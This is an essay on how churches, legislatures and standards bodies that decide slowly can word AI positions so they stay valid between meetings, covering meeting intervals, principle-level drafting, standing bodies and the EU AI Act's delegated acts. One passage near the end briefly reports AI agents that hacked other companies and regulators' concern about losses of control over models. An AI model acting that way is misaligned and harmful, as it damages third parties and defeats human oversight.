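# How slow-cycle institutions can write AI positions that stay valid between meetings

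## Which institutions decide slowly, and how an AI position goes out of date

Churches, legislatures, standards organisations and treaty conferences all take official positions on artificial intelligence (AI), and many of them can do so only once every few years. Religious bodies have been especially active. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *The Faith Dimension* lists examples from a 2019 statement of principles by the Southern Baptist Convention's policy arm to guidelines that took effect in Vatican City in January 2025. The companies that build AI replace their leading models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT, several times a year, so a position can go out of date long before the body that adopted it meets again.

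A slow-cycle institution can adopt or change its official positions only at meetings held years apart or through a procedure that takes years. A position is any text in which an institution officially sets out what it holds, asks for or requires, such as a resolution, a statute, a technical standard or a social teaching. Whether an institution is slow-cycle doesn't depend on its size. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, meets every year and can change its positions each time, so it is not slow-cycle. Four other American denominations cannot change theirs every year, and *Faith leaders bring ethical concerns, curiosity to AI debate at multi-denominational conference* (Paulsen, 2025) reported that all four were separately working on churchwide statements about AI.

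### How far apart the meetings are

The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) has the shortest cycle of the four, with a General Assembly every two years. The Episcopal Church's two-house legislature meets every three years, and its next meeting is in July 2027, according to The Episcopal Church's *Dates announced for 82nd General Convention* (2025). The Evangelical Lutheran Church in America (ELCA) also meets every three years under its constitution (ELCA, 2026). The United Methodist Church usually leaves four years between its General Conferences. The gap matters more there than in the other three because only the General Conference can set official policy or speak for the denomination, according to the United Methodist Church's *General Conference*.

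International church bodies are slower still. The World Council of Churches ordinarily holds an assembly every eight years under its constitution. Anglican bishops from around the world gather at the Lambeth Conference about once a decade, according to the Anglican Communion's *The Lambeth Conference*.

Secular bodies can be just as slow. The Texas Legislature sits for up to 140 days every two years, according to Texas State Law Library's *89th Regular Legislative Session Kicks Off* (2025). Committees at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes technical standards, review each standard at least every five years, according to OECD's *ISO Systematic Review (SR)*. ISO has no single meeting at which everything comes up for decision.

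| Institution | Stated interval | Next regular decision point | Age of a text by then, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Legislature | 2 years | January 2027 | 33 |
| Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) | 2 years | June 2028 | 33 |
| Episcopal Church | 3 years | July 2027 | 45 |
| ELCA | 3 years | August 2028 | 45 |
| United Methodist Church | 4 years | May 2028 | 57 |
| ISO standards | Review within 5 years | Differs by standard | 96 |
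| World Council of Churches | About 8 years | 2030 | 105 |
| Lambeth Conference | About 10 years | About 2032, at the usual interval | 129 |

The last column assumes that the drafters finished nine months before the meeting that adopted the text. For ISO it assumes three years of drafting, for reasons given below.

Institutions can go much longer between meetings than their schedules state. The Methodists put off their 2020 conference until April 2024 because of the pandemic, leaving eight years between conferences apart from a special session in 2019 (Smith 2024, *What to know about United Methodists' first major meeting since its breakup*). The bishops at Lambeth went fourteen years without meeting, from 2008 to 2022 (Prospect, *Will this summer's Lambeth Conference unite the church?*). By the Lambeth Conference's own count, the 2022 gathering was the fifteenth since 1867, so even the average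 gap is about eleven years.

Some bodies can act before their next regular meeting. The governor of Texas can call lawmakers back for 30-day special sessions, but the governor picks the topics (Texas Council for Developmental Disabilities, *Texas Legislative News*, 2025). Two-thirds of the ELCA's Church Council, its board of directors, can call a special assembly. These are exceptional measures, and a drafter who counts on one is relying on someone else to make AI a top priority.

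### How old a text gets

An AI position starts to go out of date when its drafters stop taking in new information, so a text on a three-year cycle is more than three years old by the next meeting. If drafting ends *d* months before adoption and the next meeting comes *I* months after it, the text is *d* months old on the day of the vote and *d + I* months old when the body can first replace it. Any postponement makes it older still.

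If a committee finishes a resolution nine months before a convention that is held every three years, the resolution is already 9 months old when the delegates adopt it. It is 27 months old halfway to the next convention and 45 months old, or nearly four years, when that convention can replace it.

The same delays add up in Texas, where the legislature convenes in regular session on the second Tuesday of January in odd-numbered years. Members could file bills for the 2025 session from November 12, 2024, and most new laws took effect on September 1, 2025. The next regular session opens on January 12, 2027. If its laws also take effect on September 1, a provision from a bill filed on that first day in 2024 will be almost 34 months old before a new one replaces it, almost 10 months longer than the two-year cycle. That doesn't count the time spent writing the bill.

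Nine months is also an optimistic drafting time for a major church text. Under the ELCA constitution, a social statement, the church's most authoritative kind of teaching on public questions, must follow a development policy that the Church Council has approved. The Conference of Bishops then reviews the draft, the Council approves and recommends it, and two-thirds of the voting members at an assembly must approve it. The bishops are only required to meet twice a year, so a draft that just misses one meeting may wait months for the next.

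Standards take longest to write. An older ISO planning guide allows three years for developing a standard on the default track and two on the accelerated one. The 96 months in the table are three years of development plus five until a compulsory review. If the committee then takes another three years to revise the standard, the original text will be eleven years old when its replacement appears. That is close to a worst case, because a committee can start a review early and its members can update a draft while they work on it. Still, it is normal for a standard to be two or three years old when it is published.

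The gap between two past ELCA assemblies shows how much AI can change before a church can replace its position. Mitten Synod's *Churchwide Assembly* gives their dates as August 2022 and July 28 to August 2, 2025. If a committee had finished a resolution on AI in November 2021, nine months before the 2022 assembly, the first regular assembly able to replace it would have met 45 months later, in 2025. In those 45 months, OpenAI released ChatGPT, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o3. Anthropic released six main versions of Claude, from the first Claude to Claude 4, and Google released four of Gemini, from 1.0 to 2.5. These eighteen major releases don't include small variants, image generators or other companies' models. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the 2025 assembly closed.

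The count of eighteen depends on what one calls major, and a stricter judge might get it down to ten. The change in the kind of system matters more for a drafter, because eighteen slightly better versions of the same thing would have left a text much less out of date. The committee of November 2021 would have been writing a year before the public had a general-purpose chatbot. By the time anyone could amend its work, the leading models could handle images and speech, work through a problem at length before answering, and carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

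### Four questions for an old text

A position is valid between meetings if it is still true in its factual claims, still applicable to the systems in use, and still something the institution would endorse. That definition is too loose to grade a real document with, so it helps to break it into four questions:

1. Are its factual claims still true?
2. Do its categories still sort the systems in use?
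3. Can the action it asks for still be taken?
4. Does it still decide cases in a way the body would endorse?

Facts are the easiest to check and often the least important, since many sit in a preamble that nobody applies. They can also be wrong from the start. Paulsen's article dates the release of "ChatGPT-4" to November 2022, but the chatbot released that month ran on GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. The error is minor in a news story, but if a resolution repeated it in its preamble, it would stand for three years under the church's name, and a reader who spotted it would have reason to doubt the rest.

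Categories matter more, because they determine what the text covers. A rule about "chatbots" fits a program that answers questions in a window, but it fits badly once the same program can post on social networks for a congregation without anyone checking. At the 2025 conference that Paulsen covered, Scott Lyon, who founded a company that makes digital tools for spiritual growth, described a spectrum of trust that runs from mundane jobs, such as handling a mailing list, to full autonomy in a public-facing role. His scale depends on how much a congregation hands over, so it has a place for new products without the additions that a list of product types would need.

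Events unrelated to AI can make a request impossible to carry out. The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) closed its World Mission office between assemblies, so any older resolution that had given that office a job no longer had the staff meant to carry it out. Changes in technology can also make a request impossible. At the same conference Lorenzo Lebrija, a member of the Episcopal Church's AI task force, asked whether the church should warn against building artificial general intelligence, which Lebrija provisionally defined as a system able to do "any intellectual task that a human can". A church can usefully ask companies not to build such a system while they are still deciding whether to. Once they have built it, no one can act on that request, and the church needs a new one about what should happen next.

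The question about cases is the hardest, because a text can fail it even when every word is still true and clear. Suppose a church rules that AI may support its staff but not replace them. When the delegates vote, they picture software that fixes the spelling in a service bulletin. Victoria Linner, a seminary student at the conference, described a chatbot that can produce the whole bulletin on command, and wondered whether the parish employee who used to write it was now out of a job. A pastor who still reads the bulletin before printing it can call this support, and the wording allows that, but the delegates might well be appalled. Answering the question means applying the old text to new cases and comparing the results with what the body's members would decide today, which takes judgement and sometimes a guess.

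### Going out of date is different from losing a vote

Positions also lapse when different people come to power. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term. He revoked it because his administration disagreed with the policy, not because a new AI system had made it unworkable. The revocation is therefore not evidence of how quickly advances in AI make a policy out of date.

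Churches also reverse their positions. The 2024 Methodist conference was the denomination's first major meeting since its breakup over LGBTQ inclusion. With many conservative congregations gone, the delegates removed a ban on gay clergy that was still as clear and easy to apply as when earlier delegates wrote it.

A text has gone out of date if the delegates who adopted it would change it after seeing everything that has happened since. If they would keep it and only a different set of delegates would drop it, a repeal is a reversal. For example, Nicholas Knisely, the Episcopal bishop of Rhode Island and another member of the task force, said in 2025 that he was not particularly worried about an AI doomsday in his lifetime. Suppose a church adopted that forecast. If later events frightened the people who had voted for it into changing their minds, the forecast would be out of date. If nothing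 much happened and the next convention dropped it because it had elected more anxious deputies, that would be a reversal.

The distinction matters to drafters because protecting against one problem can make the other worse. Under the ELCA constitution, any matter that needed a two-thirds vote to pass needs a two-thirds vote to amend or repeal. This prevents a narrow majority with new opinions from changing a social statement. It also lets a little over a third of the voters keep an obsolete paragraph in force for another three years.

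### Four ways to draft for the gap

Drafters have four main ways to keep a position valid until the next meeting, and many texts combine them. Principle-level wording states values, duties and responsible parties and leaves out particular technologies, products and numbers. A standing body is an office, committee or task force that the main body authorizes to act between meetings. Expiry and review clauses set a date on which the text either ends unless the institution renews it (a sunset clause) or stays in force but must be reviewed (a review clause). A conditional trigger changes what the text requires once a stated, observable condition is met, such as a model's training computation exceeding a set amount.

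The approaches differ in who responds when the world changes, and when. Under general principles, whoever applies the text responds case by case, with no further vote. With a standing body, the job falls to a few people whom the members may hardly know. Fixed dates leave it to the full assembly, which has to wait until the date arrives. Drafters who use triggers try to settle the response in advance, which works only if they can name today what will matter in three years. Drafters who think values are stable and technology is unpredictable will lean towards principles, while those who suspect that readers will interpret broad wording however they like will want someone to have the authority to say what it means.

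## The case for stating principles and leaving the technology out

The most direct way to keep a position from going out of date is to state principles and leave out anything a new product could make false. Supporters of this approach start from the observation that values change more slowly than tools. Suppose a church decided in 1990 that pastors must keep private whatever people confide to them. That duty still covers a pastor who uses software that transcribes a counselling session and sends the recording to a company's servers. Nobody at the meeting had heard of such software, yet no later assembly has to amend the wording. If the meeting had instead banned tape recorders from counselling rooms, the ban would now be nearly useless.

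General duties apply to unforeseen systems because they concern people and outcomes that existed before the systems did. A duty not to deceive covers both a forged letter and a cloned voice on the telephone, and its drafters didn't have to predict voice cloning. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, made this point to American senators in 2006 when he asked them to update a surveillance law. He said nobody should have expected the legislators of 1978 to predict the future of telecommunications, and nobody should expect it of the senators.

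Large assemblies can also agree on principles when they would split over products. Some Lutherans regard AI as a threat to human existence and others as a source of almost unlimited promise. Delegates from both camps can vote for the principle that a pastor is responsible for whatever the church sends out in the pastor's name, but they probably would not reach a two-thirds majority to ban or endorse one company's chatbot. Governments also find it easier to agree on principles, as OECD members did when they adopted a common set for AI in 2019.

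### Technology neutrality

Lawyers call this approach technology neutrality, meaning that a text should regulate effects or functions, whatever technique produces them. A government that wants lower carbon emissions could order power stations to install a particular kind of boiler, or it could cap total emissions, let companies trade permits and leave them to decide how to comply. The cap still makes sense after someone invents a better boiler. The European Union has favoured technology neutrality since the late 1990s and built it into its 2002 framework for telecommunications so that competing networks would face the same rules.

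American surveillance law shows what can happen when a rule depends on a particular technology. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, officials generally needed a court order to intercept a call between the United States and another country if they tapped a wire inside the United States. They often needed none if the call travelled by radio, including by satellite. By the intelligence agencies' account, this worked well enough in 1978, when satellites carried most overseas calls. Telephone companies then laid fibre-optic cables under the oceans and moved the calls onto them. Although Congress had not changed the distinction, officials now needed court orders for surveillance they had previously been free to carry out. Congress dropped the distinction for foreign targets abroad in 2008.

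### Rules and standards

A text can avoid naming any technology and still decide a great deal or very little in advance. The legal scholar Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, drew the distinction by asking when a law gets its content. With a rule, lawmakers fix the content before people act. With a standard, a judge or other official fixes it afterwards, when applying the law to what someone did. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. (Standards in this sense have nothing to do with the technical standards that ISO publishes.)

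Drafters sometimes assume that a rule has to name a technology and that a neutral text has to be vague. Neither is true, as these four ways of writing about the same subject show:

| | Names a technology | Names none |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Congregations may not use chatbots to write letters of condolence. | A member of the pastoral staff must write every letter of condolence. |
| Standard | Congregations must use chatbots with pastoral sensitivity. | Congregations must care for the bereaved personally. |

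Kaplow weighs the cost of writing a law against the cost of using it. Rules usually cost more to write, because someone has to work out the answers beforehand. Standards usually cost more to use, because people have to guess how an official will judge their conduct and the official has to work out an answer for each case. A simplified version of the comparison fits in one line. Let *D* be the extra cost of drafting a rule, *s* the extra cost of applying a standard to one case, *a* the number of cases a year and *L* the number of years before the rule goes out of date. The rule is worth writing only if

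*a* × *L* × *s* > *D*.

Suppose a committee needs 400 more hours to write a detailed rule than to state a principle as a standard, and each case takes two more hours to settle under the standard. The rule saves time overall only after 200 cases. If a denomination's head office sees 100 cases a year, the rule has to stay accurate for two years to make up for the extra drafting. AI tends to shorten the time a rule stays accurate. If the rule is obsolete after eighteen months, it has saved only 300 hours, and the committee should have written a standard.

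The same calculation can favour a rule, though. If 5,000 congregations each face the question twice a year, a rule makes up for the effort of drafting it in about a week, so it hardly matters that the rule will be obsolete in eighteen months. Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out what it requires. A parish secretary who reads that the church must care for the bereaved personally may not know whether the church objects to software that drafts the letters. For questions that come up every week, a drafter who wants the text to last should look first for a rule that names no technology, such as the one in the table that requires a member of the pastoral staff to write the letter.

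### Writing the text

The technique comes down to five edits, which are easiest to follow on a bad sentence. Suppose a church committee had written this in January 2023:

> Chatbots such as ChatGPT cannot look anything up and will stay unreliable for years, so they must not answer members' pastoral questions.

1. **Name the responsible person, not the device.** The sentence gives an order to a chatbot, and no church can call a chatbot to account. The duty belongs to the pastor and the church council.
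2. **State the harm, not the method.** The committee presumably feared that someone in distress would get advice that nobody in the church had considered. A form letter could do the same harm with no AI involved, so the text should describe the harm.
3. **Define by function.** If the text still has to mention machines, it should describe what they do. "Any system that composes a reply" includes a telephone line with a synthetic voice, which a reader might not think of as a chatbot.
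4. **Keep illustrations in an annex.** People need examples, and "ChatGPT on a parish website" is a good one. It belongs in a dated annex, with a line stating that the main text also covers cases missing from the annex. Without that line, someone will argue that whatever the annex leaves out is allowed.
5. **Cut predictions.** OpenAI gave ChatGPT access to the web within the year, so the first claim soon became false. The forecast that chatbots would stay unreliable for years should go too.

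The fifth edit often exposes a confusion about reasons. If the committee would keep its ban even for a perfectly reliable chatbot, then unreliability was never the real reason, and a critic who proves that the chatbot has improved has proved nothing relevant. If the committee would lift the ban, then it has adopted a condition and should write it as one. In this example the real reason is that someone should pay attention to the person asking, and the rewritten text might read:

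> The pastor and the church council are responsible for every reply the congregation gives to a request for pastoral care. They must make sure a member of the pastoral staff considers each request, no matter what helps write the reply.

This version would have stayed valid through every release since 2023. It also gives a better answer when someone writes to the church in despair at two in the morning. An automatic reply, which the original sentence banned, can give the number of a crisis line, and the pastor can call after breakfast. But "considers" is a standard that leaves a good deal open. A pastor who skims a list of forty automatic replies on Friday afternoon might sincerely claim to have considered each one.

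### Two churches that worked from older teaching

Two church texts from 2026 apply this approach to AI on a larger scale. ELCA staff wrote *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and ELCA Social Teaching*, which they describe as a beginning and not the church's final word. They say the paper "does not introduce new social teaching". The church had not yet started an official process of discernment on AI, so the staff worked from social statements that assemblies had already adopted. They relied most on *Genetics, Faith and Responsibility* from 2011, which 15 of the paper's 26 footnotes cite.

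The genetics statement contains a general command: "Respect and promote the community of life with justice and wisdom." Respect comes first and sets a minimum that any use of technology has to meet. Promotion means using human inventiveness for the good of creation, and it may never override respect. The statement then breaks justice down into four principles:

- Sufficiency: people should be able to meet their basic needs.
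- Sustainability: the present generation should not live at the expense of later ones.
- Solidarity: the benefits should not go mainly to those who already have power.
- Participation: people whom a technology affects should have a say in it.

Wisdom means drawing on experts, staying humble and taking precautions against grave harm that is plausible but uncertain.

None of that wording is about genes, so the staff could apply it to AI without changing it. They concluded from solidarity that the church should resist biased systems and seek equal access to useful ones, and from participation that a neighborhood where a company might build a data center deserves a serious hearing. The delegates of 2011 can hardly have had AI data centers in mind, so their general wording did cover something they did not foresee. But this was not a hard test, because the church applied the teaching itself and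 had every reason to find that it fit. A case in which the old teaching gave an answer the church didn't want would be stronger evidence, but the paper contains none.

The paper also raises the question of whether an assembly needs a new position if its old teaching already covers AI. A new statement would still help in practice, because a pastor looking for guidance on AI is unlikely to open one on genetics.

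Pope Leo XIV has a much longer record to draw on. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a letter setting out teaching for the whole Catholic Church, gives its subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". In that phrase, the human person is what needs protecting, and AI only identifies the period. Leo treats Catholic social doctrine as a fixed core that the church applies to new conditions. He signed the letter on May 15, 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII responded to the industrial revolution, and the Vatican released it on May 25.

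*Rerum Novarum* is perhaps the best evidence for principle-level wording. Leo XIII wrote about wages, working hours and the right of workers to form associations, and hardly mentioned particular machines. His demand that a wage be enough to support a worker who lives frugally applies unchanged to a warehouse where software assigns the shifts. But the letter also describes women as naturally suited to work in the home, and few Catholics today would defend that sentence as he wrote it. Leaving out the technology doesn't keep values from going out of date. There is also some selection bias in this example, because the church celebrates the anniversaries only of letters that people still remember.

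### Who ends up deciding

Critics of general wording argue that it leaves the real decision to whoever interprets it, and the Lutheran paper supports their case. Under the principle of participation, it demands that every application of AI have "human beings in the loop" who remain accountable for its use, and that corporations be liable for egregious harm. The ELCA staff cite a 1999 social statement on economic life in support, but nobody who voted for that statement was voting on how closely people should supervise AI. Taken literally, the demand for humans in the loop covers the spam filter on a bishop's email account, which deletes messages without anyone watching. Another reader could start from the same principle and ask only that people have a say before an institution adopts a system that affects them.

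The paper leaves a similar choice open on regulation. In one passage the staff require regulators to justify their rules by specified concerns about potential harm. In another they favour restriction over development when uncertainty overwhelms the usual methods of assessing risk and the possible damage extends to the earth's limits or to future generations. A congregation that wants to stop a data center would be using the church's teaching correctly if it quoted the passage on precaution, and so would a neighbouring congregation that welcomes the jobs and asks which harm the opponents have specified.

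Supporters can reply that rules need interpreters too, and that someone who decides a case when it arises knows more than the delegates did when they voted. Both points are true, but a more useful reply is that general wording can still rank values. Because the Lutherans put respect before promotion, a system that brings large benefits by violating people's dignity fails their test, whether it edits genes or screens job applicants. Drafters can decide many cases this way without mentioning a device. They can also state who may interpret the text. If they don't, someone will interpret it anyway, probably whichever staff member at headquarters receives the question.

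### Wording that grows without a vote

Critics of technology-neutral surveillance laws accept that a call shouldn't gain or lose protection because it travels by cable. But they argue that some differences between technologies deserve different treatment, because one tool may reveal far more about a person than another. When the US Congress removed the distinction between wire and radio from surveillance law in 2008, it set the same low standard for every medium, including media not yet invented, whose effects on privacy no legislator could have studied.

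Obsolescence can even be useful, on this view. A law that names its technology eventually stops fitting, and officials who want the power renewed have to come back to the legislature and argue for it. Intelligence officials had to do that between 2006 and 2008. With neutral wording, a new technology no longer forces the debate. (Congress did put an expiry date on the 2008 powers, which brings the debate back on a schedule.)

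Neutral wording also didn't free the law from assumptions about technology. The 2008 law depends on where the target is instead of how the call travels, and officials often can't tell where an email user is. In April 2009 the Justice Department and the director of national intelligence reported to the surveillance court that the National Security Agency had collected large numbers of Americans' domestic emails. Difficulty locating people was apparently one cause.

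The objection is strongest against permissions. A neutral permission expands whenever someone invents a more powerful tool, and nobody votes on the expansion. Suppose a church had ruled in 2005 that clergy may use digital tools to prepare sermons. The delegates had searchable Bibles in mind, but the wording now allows a pastor to read out a sermon written entirely by a machine. If they had allowed digital tools only for searching and comparing texts, the permission would have stayed close to what they intended. A neutral duty also expands with new tools, but its expansion adds protection. Drafters can therefore answer much of the objection by wording duties broadly and permissions narrowly.

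That advice matters more to a slow-cycle institution than to a legislature that sits all year. If a ban on a named technology stops applying because the technology has changed, Congress can take the matter up the following month, but the United Methodists might have to wait four years, with no protection in the meantime.

### When the framework is wrong

Schrepel (2025) argues in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* that no one can write lasting rules for a technology like AI. Engineers can make a fabric waterproof because water always behaves the same way, but AI systems keep acquiring abilities that nobody predicted from earlier versions, so lawmakers have no fixed behaviour to guard against. Broad wording can cover variation within a framework, such as a more accurate version of a familiar product, but it can't repair a framework that rests on a false assumption. Schrepel's main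 example is the EU's AI Act, whose drafters had to add a chapter on general-purpose AI models partway through. Schrepel also argues that no definitions, however elastic, could have accounted for AI agents, which act on their own and interact with one another.

This is a strong argument against long lists of product categories, and a weaker one against statements of value. Schrepel would keep liability and fundamental rights stable in the main law and let technical thresholds and methods of assessing risk change through faster procedures. Supporters of principles could accept that division. They would disagree with Schrepel mainly about which parts of a text are principles. The EU's original plan to regulate AI systems by their intended purpose looked like a principle because it named no technique, but it turned out to describe how people used AI in 2021. Schrepel also criticises the Act because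 only a full legislative procedure can change its definition of an AI system, the wording most exposed to changes in the technology, while the European Commission can amend the annexes by itself.

Church texts contain hidden descriptions of this kind too. The Lutheran demand for a human in the loop assumes that someone is using the system and could step in. But if a volunteer set up an AI agent to run a congregation's social media accounts and then moved to another city, the agent could go on posting for months. The church council would still be responsible for it, but no human would be in the loop. The rewritten sentence about pastoral care has the same weakness. It assumes that few enough requests arrive for human staff to consider them, which might stop being true if asking a church for help became as easy as speaking to a phone.

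A drafter can look for these assumptions before the vote by writing beside each sentence what would have to be true for it to make sense, then asking whether any company is working to make that untrue. If one is, the sentence describes current technology, even if it names no product, and belongs in a part of the text that someone has the authority to change before the next assembly.

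## The case for giving a standing body authority between meetings

Moving a sentence likely to become outdated into an annex helps only if someone has the authority to rewrite the annex before the next assembly. Institutions usually give that authority to a standing body.

The first reason to give a standing body authority is that it can give AI more attention than delegates can. Delegates to a church convention also deal with budgets, elections and worship, and they may spend only an afternoon on AI, which is too little time to take in three years of change. A small permanent staff can follow the field every week and hear from the people who have to use the text. Suppose a denomination told its congregations in 2024 to check every message that a chatbot drafts before sending it. Once parishes start using AI agents, which write and send messages on their own, the rule no longer fits, because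 there is no draft to check. The office that answers parish secretaries' emails would find out within weeks, but the delegates would not hear of the problem until the next convention, and only if someone raised it.

A standing body also keeps the text more current. If a standing committee meets every six months and finishes its drafts three months before each meeting, it can replace an annex nine months after drafting it. On a three-year cycle, the principles in the main text still reach 45 months old, but they can stay valid that long.

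Mark Douglas, a member of the committee that wrote the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.)'s AI policy, wrote in PASTCF's *AI, GA, and the PCUSA* when the work had barely begun. AI was moving so fast, he said, that the policy might be outdated by the time an assembly approved it, or else too broad for anyone to apply. An assembly can avoid this problem by adopting a broad text and putting a standing body in charge of applying it.

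Supporters answer the worry that a committee would end up running the church's policy by pointing out that the assembly writes the committee's mandate. Delegates decide which subjects it may deal with, who appoints its members, what it may do alone and when it must stop. Somebody still makes decisions when there is no mandate. ELCA staff, for example, worked out what older social statements imply for AI before the church had begun any official process. A mandate at least sets limits that delegates have voted on.

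### Four grades of authority

Bodies that work between meetings can have very different amounts of power, from writing a report for the next convention to rewriting the convention's text. It helps to separate four grades of authority.

| Grade | What the body may do alone | If the assembly later disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Gather evidence and recommend a position | It votes the recommendation down, and nothing official has changed |
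| Speak | Make statements and lobby in the institution's name | It can issue a correction, but outsiders have already acted on the statement |
| Interpret | Decide what the adopted text requires in a new case | It can overrule the reading for later cases |
| Amend | Change part of the text | It can change the wording back, though people have followed the new version in the meantime |

The power to study is the safest one to delegate, but it helps least with a position already in force. The power to speak matters most when someone else sets the timetable. For example, a legislature that holds a hearing on AI in March won't wait for a church that meets in July of the following year.

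The power to interpret is especially useful when a position is worded as principles. If a pastor skims forty automatic replies and claims to have considered each request for pastoral care, a body with this power could rule that skimming does not count as considering, and every other congregation would then know. Drafters need to state whether such rulings are binding or advisory, since people will otherwise treat them as binding when they like the result.

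Interpretation can also turn into amendment without anyone admitting it. If the same body ruled that a pastor "considers" a request whenever a second AI system checks the first one's reply, it would have removed the human from the rule without changing its wording. An institution can guard against this by giving a committee different grades of authority over different parts of a document, so that it may rewrite the annex, interpret the main text and only make recommendations about the principles.

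### How the European Commission amends the AI Act

The European Union has worked out the power to amend in more detail than any church has. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the 27 national governments, passed the AI Act in 2024. EU treaty law lets them authorise the European Commission, the EU's executive, to change "non-essential" parts of a law without a new legislative procedure. Lawyers call such a measure a delegated act. Under the AI Act the Commission can use delegated acts to change, among other things:

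- Annex III, the list of uses that count as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants.
- The compute threshold for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and so have no single intended use. The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk, and puts extra duties on its developer, if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, the Commission must update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.
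- Annexes XI and XII, which set out what developers of those models have to document. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the clause, which ties changes to "evolving technological developments".
- Annex XIV, a list of codes for the types of AI system that independent testing bodies are qualified to assess. Legislators added this one in July 2026.

To see how the procedure works, suppose schools start using AI systems in 2028 to predict which pupils will drop out, and no entry in Annex III covers this.

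1. **The Commission checks the conditions.** Under the EU AI Act's *Article 7*, the new use must fall within an area that Annex III already lists, and education is one. The risk must also be at least as great as that of the uses on the list. The Commission has to weigh eleven criteria, among them how far the system acts autonomously, whether the people affected can realistically opt out, and how easily someone could reverse the harm.
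2. **It consults.** Every member state names experts. Parliament and the Council receive the documents at the same time as those experts do, and may send their own people to the meetings.
3. **It adopts the act and notifies both legislators on the same day.** The act has no legal force yet.
4. **The legislators have three months to object.** Either one can extend this to six months, and either one can stop the act alone. If both tell the Commission early that they won't object, it takes effect sooner. Objecting is harder than it sounds, because Parliament needs a majority of all its members, which means 361 votes out of 720 however many turn up.
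5. **If neither objects, the annex changes.** Developers of drop-out predictors now have the same duties as other makers of high-risk systems.

According to the EU AI Act's *Chapter XI*, Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time, normally with effect from the day after the decision is published, but delegated acts already in force stay in force. A legislator that lost confidence in the Commission in 2029 could stop future changes but would have to pass a law to repeal the old ones.

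The power runs for five years at a time. The first term began on August 1, 2024, so the Commission must send the legislators a report by about the start of November 2028, and they have until about the start of May 2029 to oppose an extension. If neither legislator objects, the power renews for another five years. The powers that the legislators added in 2026 run from July 27 of that year. The power to amend Annex III applies only from December 2, 2027, so the Commission cannot add any uses until 40 months into the first 60-month term.

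The Commission can't add a new area to Annex III. Religious life isn't on the list, so adding AI systems that offer spiritual counselling would take new legislation. The Commission also can't ban AI systems, so Parliament and the Council had to pass the July 2026 ban on systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

The Commission proposed that package of amendments in November 2025, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates the finished regulation to July 8, 2026. With a deadline pressing, ordinary legislation took less than eight months. A delegated act requires preparation, consultation and up to six months for objections, so it might not be much faster. Delegation therefore mostly saves effort for a legislature that sits all year, but it could save years for a church that meets every three years.

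The church would have trouble copying step four, though. Parliament and the Council can object within three months because they are in session. A triennial convention rarely meets, so unless another body held the veto, a committee under the EU's rules would face no objections for up to three years. The natural body to hold the veto is a board that meets several times a year and includes people the convention elected, such as the ELCA's Church Council.

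### Who may raise the alarm

Besides the power to amend, the AI Act set up three bodies that can each start something different.

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission and not an independent agency, can start an investigation on a complaint or on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. Since July 2026 it has had sole charge of most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Its officials can demand documents, enter business premises in the EU and seal records. A company that refuses to cooperate risks daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. When a national authority asks the office to look into a system, the office has four months to say whether it will act.

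The AI Board consists of one representative from each member state. Under the rules in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VII*, it can start a discussion by issuing opinions on its own initiative, including on whether Annex III needs changing. The AI Office attends its meetings without a vote.

The scientific panel has 60 independent experts who serve renewable 24-month terms, according to the European Commission. If a simple majority suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it belongs in the systemic-risk category, the panel can send the AI Office a reasoned warning, which the law calls a qualified alert. The European Commission's *Article 90* then allows the Commission to use its investigative powers after telling the Board, but doesn't oblige it to. The panel can therefore raise the case of a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations that proves as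 capable as larger ones, without waiting for anyone to amend that threshold.

The Commission appointed the members of the AI Act's scientific panel on June 1, 2026, 22 months after the Act entered into force (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). But the panel was in place by the autumn, when regulators had to deal with AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that had hacked other companies. On October 9 it held a special meeting about losses of control over models. Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered the AI Office's response. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies by early December, and formal investigations could open that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of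 yearly sales.

This is good evidence for having a standing body, since nobody had to reconvene a legislature to ask the companies questions. But Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents at all. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that companies use for research and development before putting them on the market. The Commission can't change that definition with a delegated act, so if the Act doesn't cover the incidents, even a fast and well-informed office will have to wait for the legislators.

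### What four churches have handed over

Churches have mostly delegated only the lowest grade of authority. In 2024 Kevin Miller proposed that the Episcopal Church's General Convention create a 15-person task force on AI with a $50,000 budget. He argued in his explanation, preserved in The Archives of the Episcopal Church's *A Task Force on AI in The Episcopal Church* (2024), that without such a study the church would fall "farther and farther behind". The convention agreed to 12 members, including one bishop, and let its two presiding officers choose them. The task force had to start by January 1, 2025, and ends with the next convention, in July 2027, unless that convention extends it. The Commission's powers, by contrast, continue by default.

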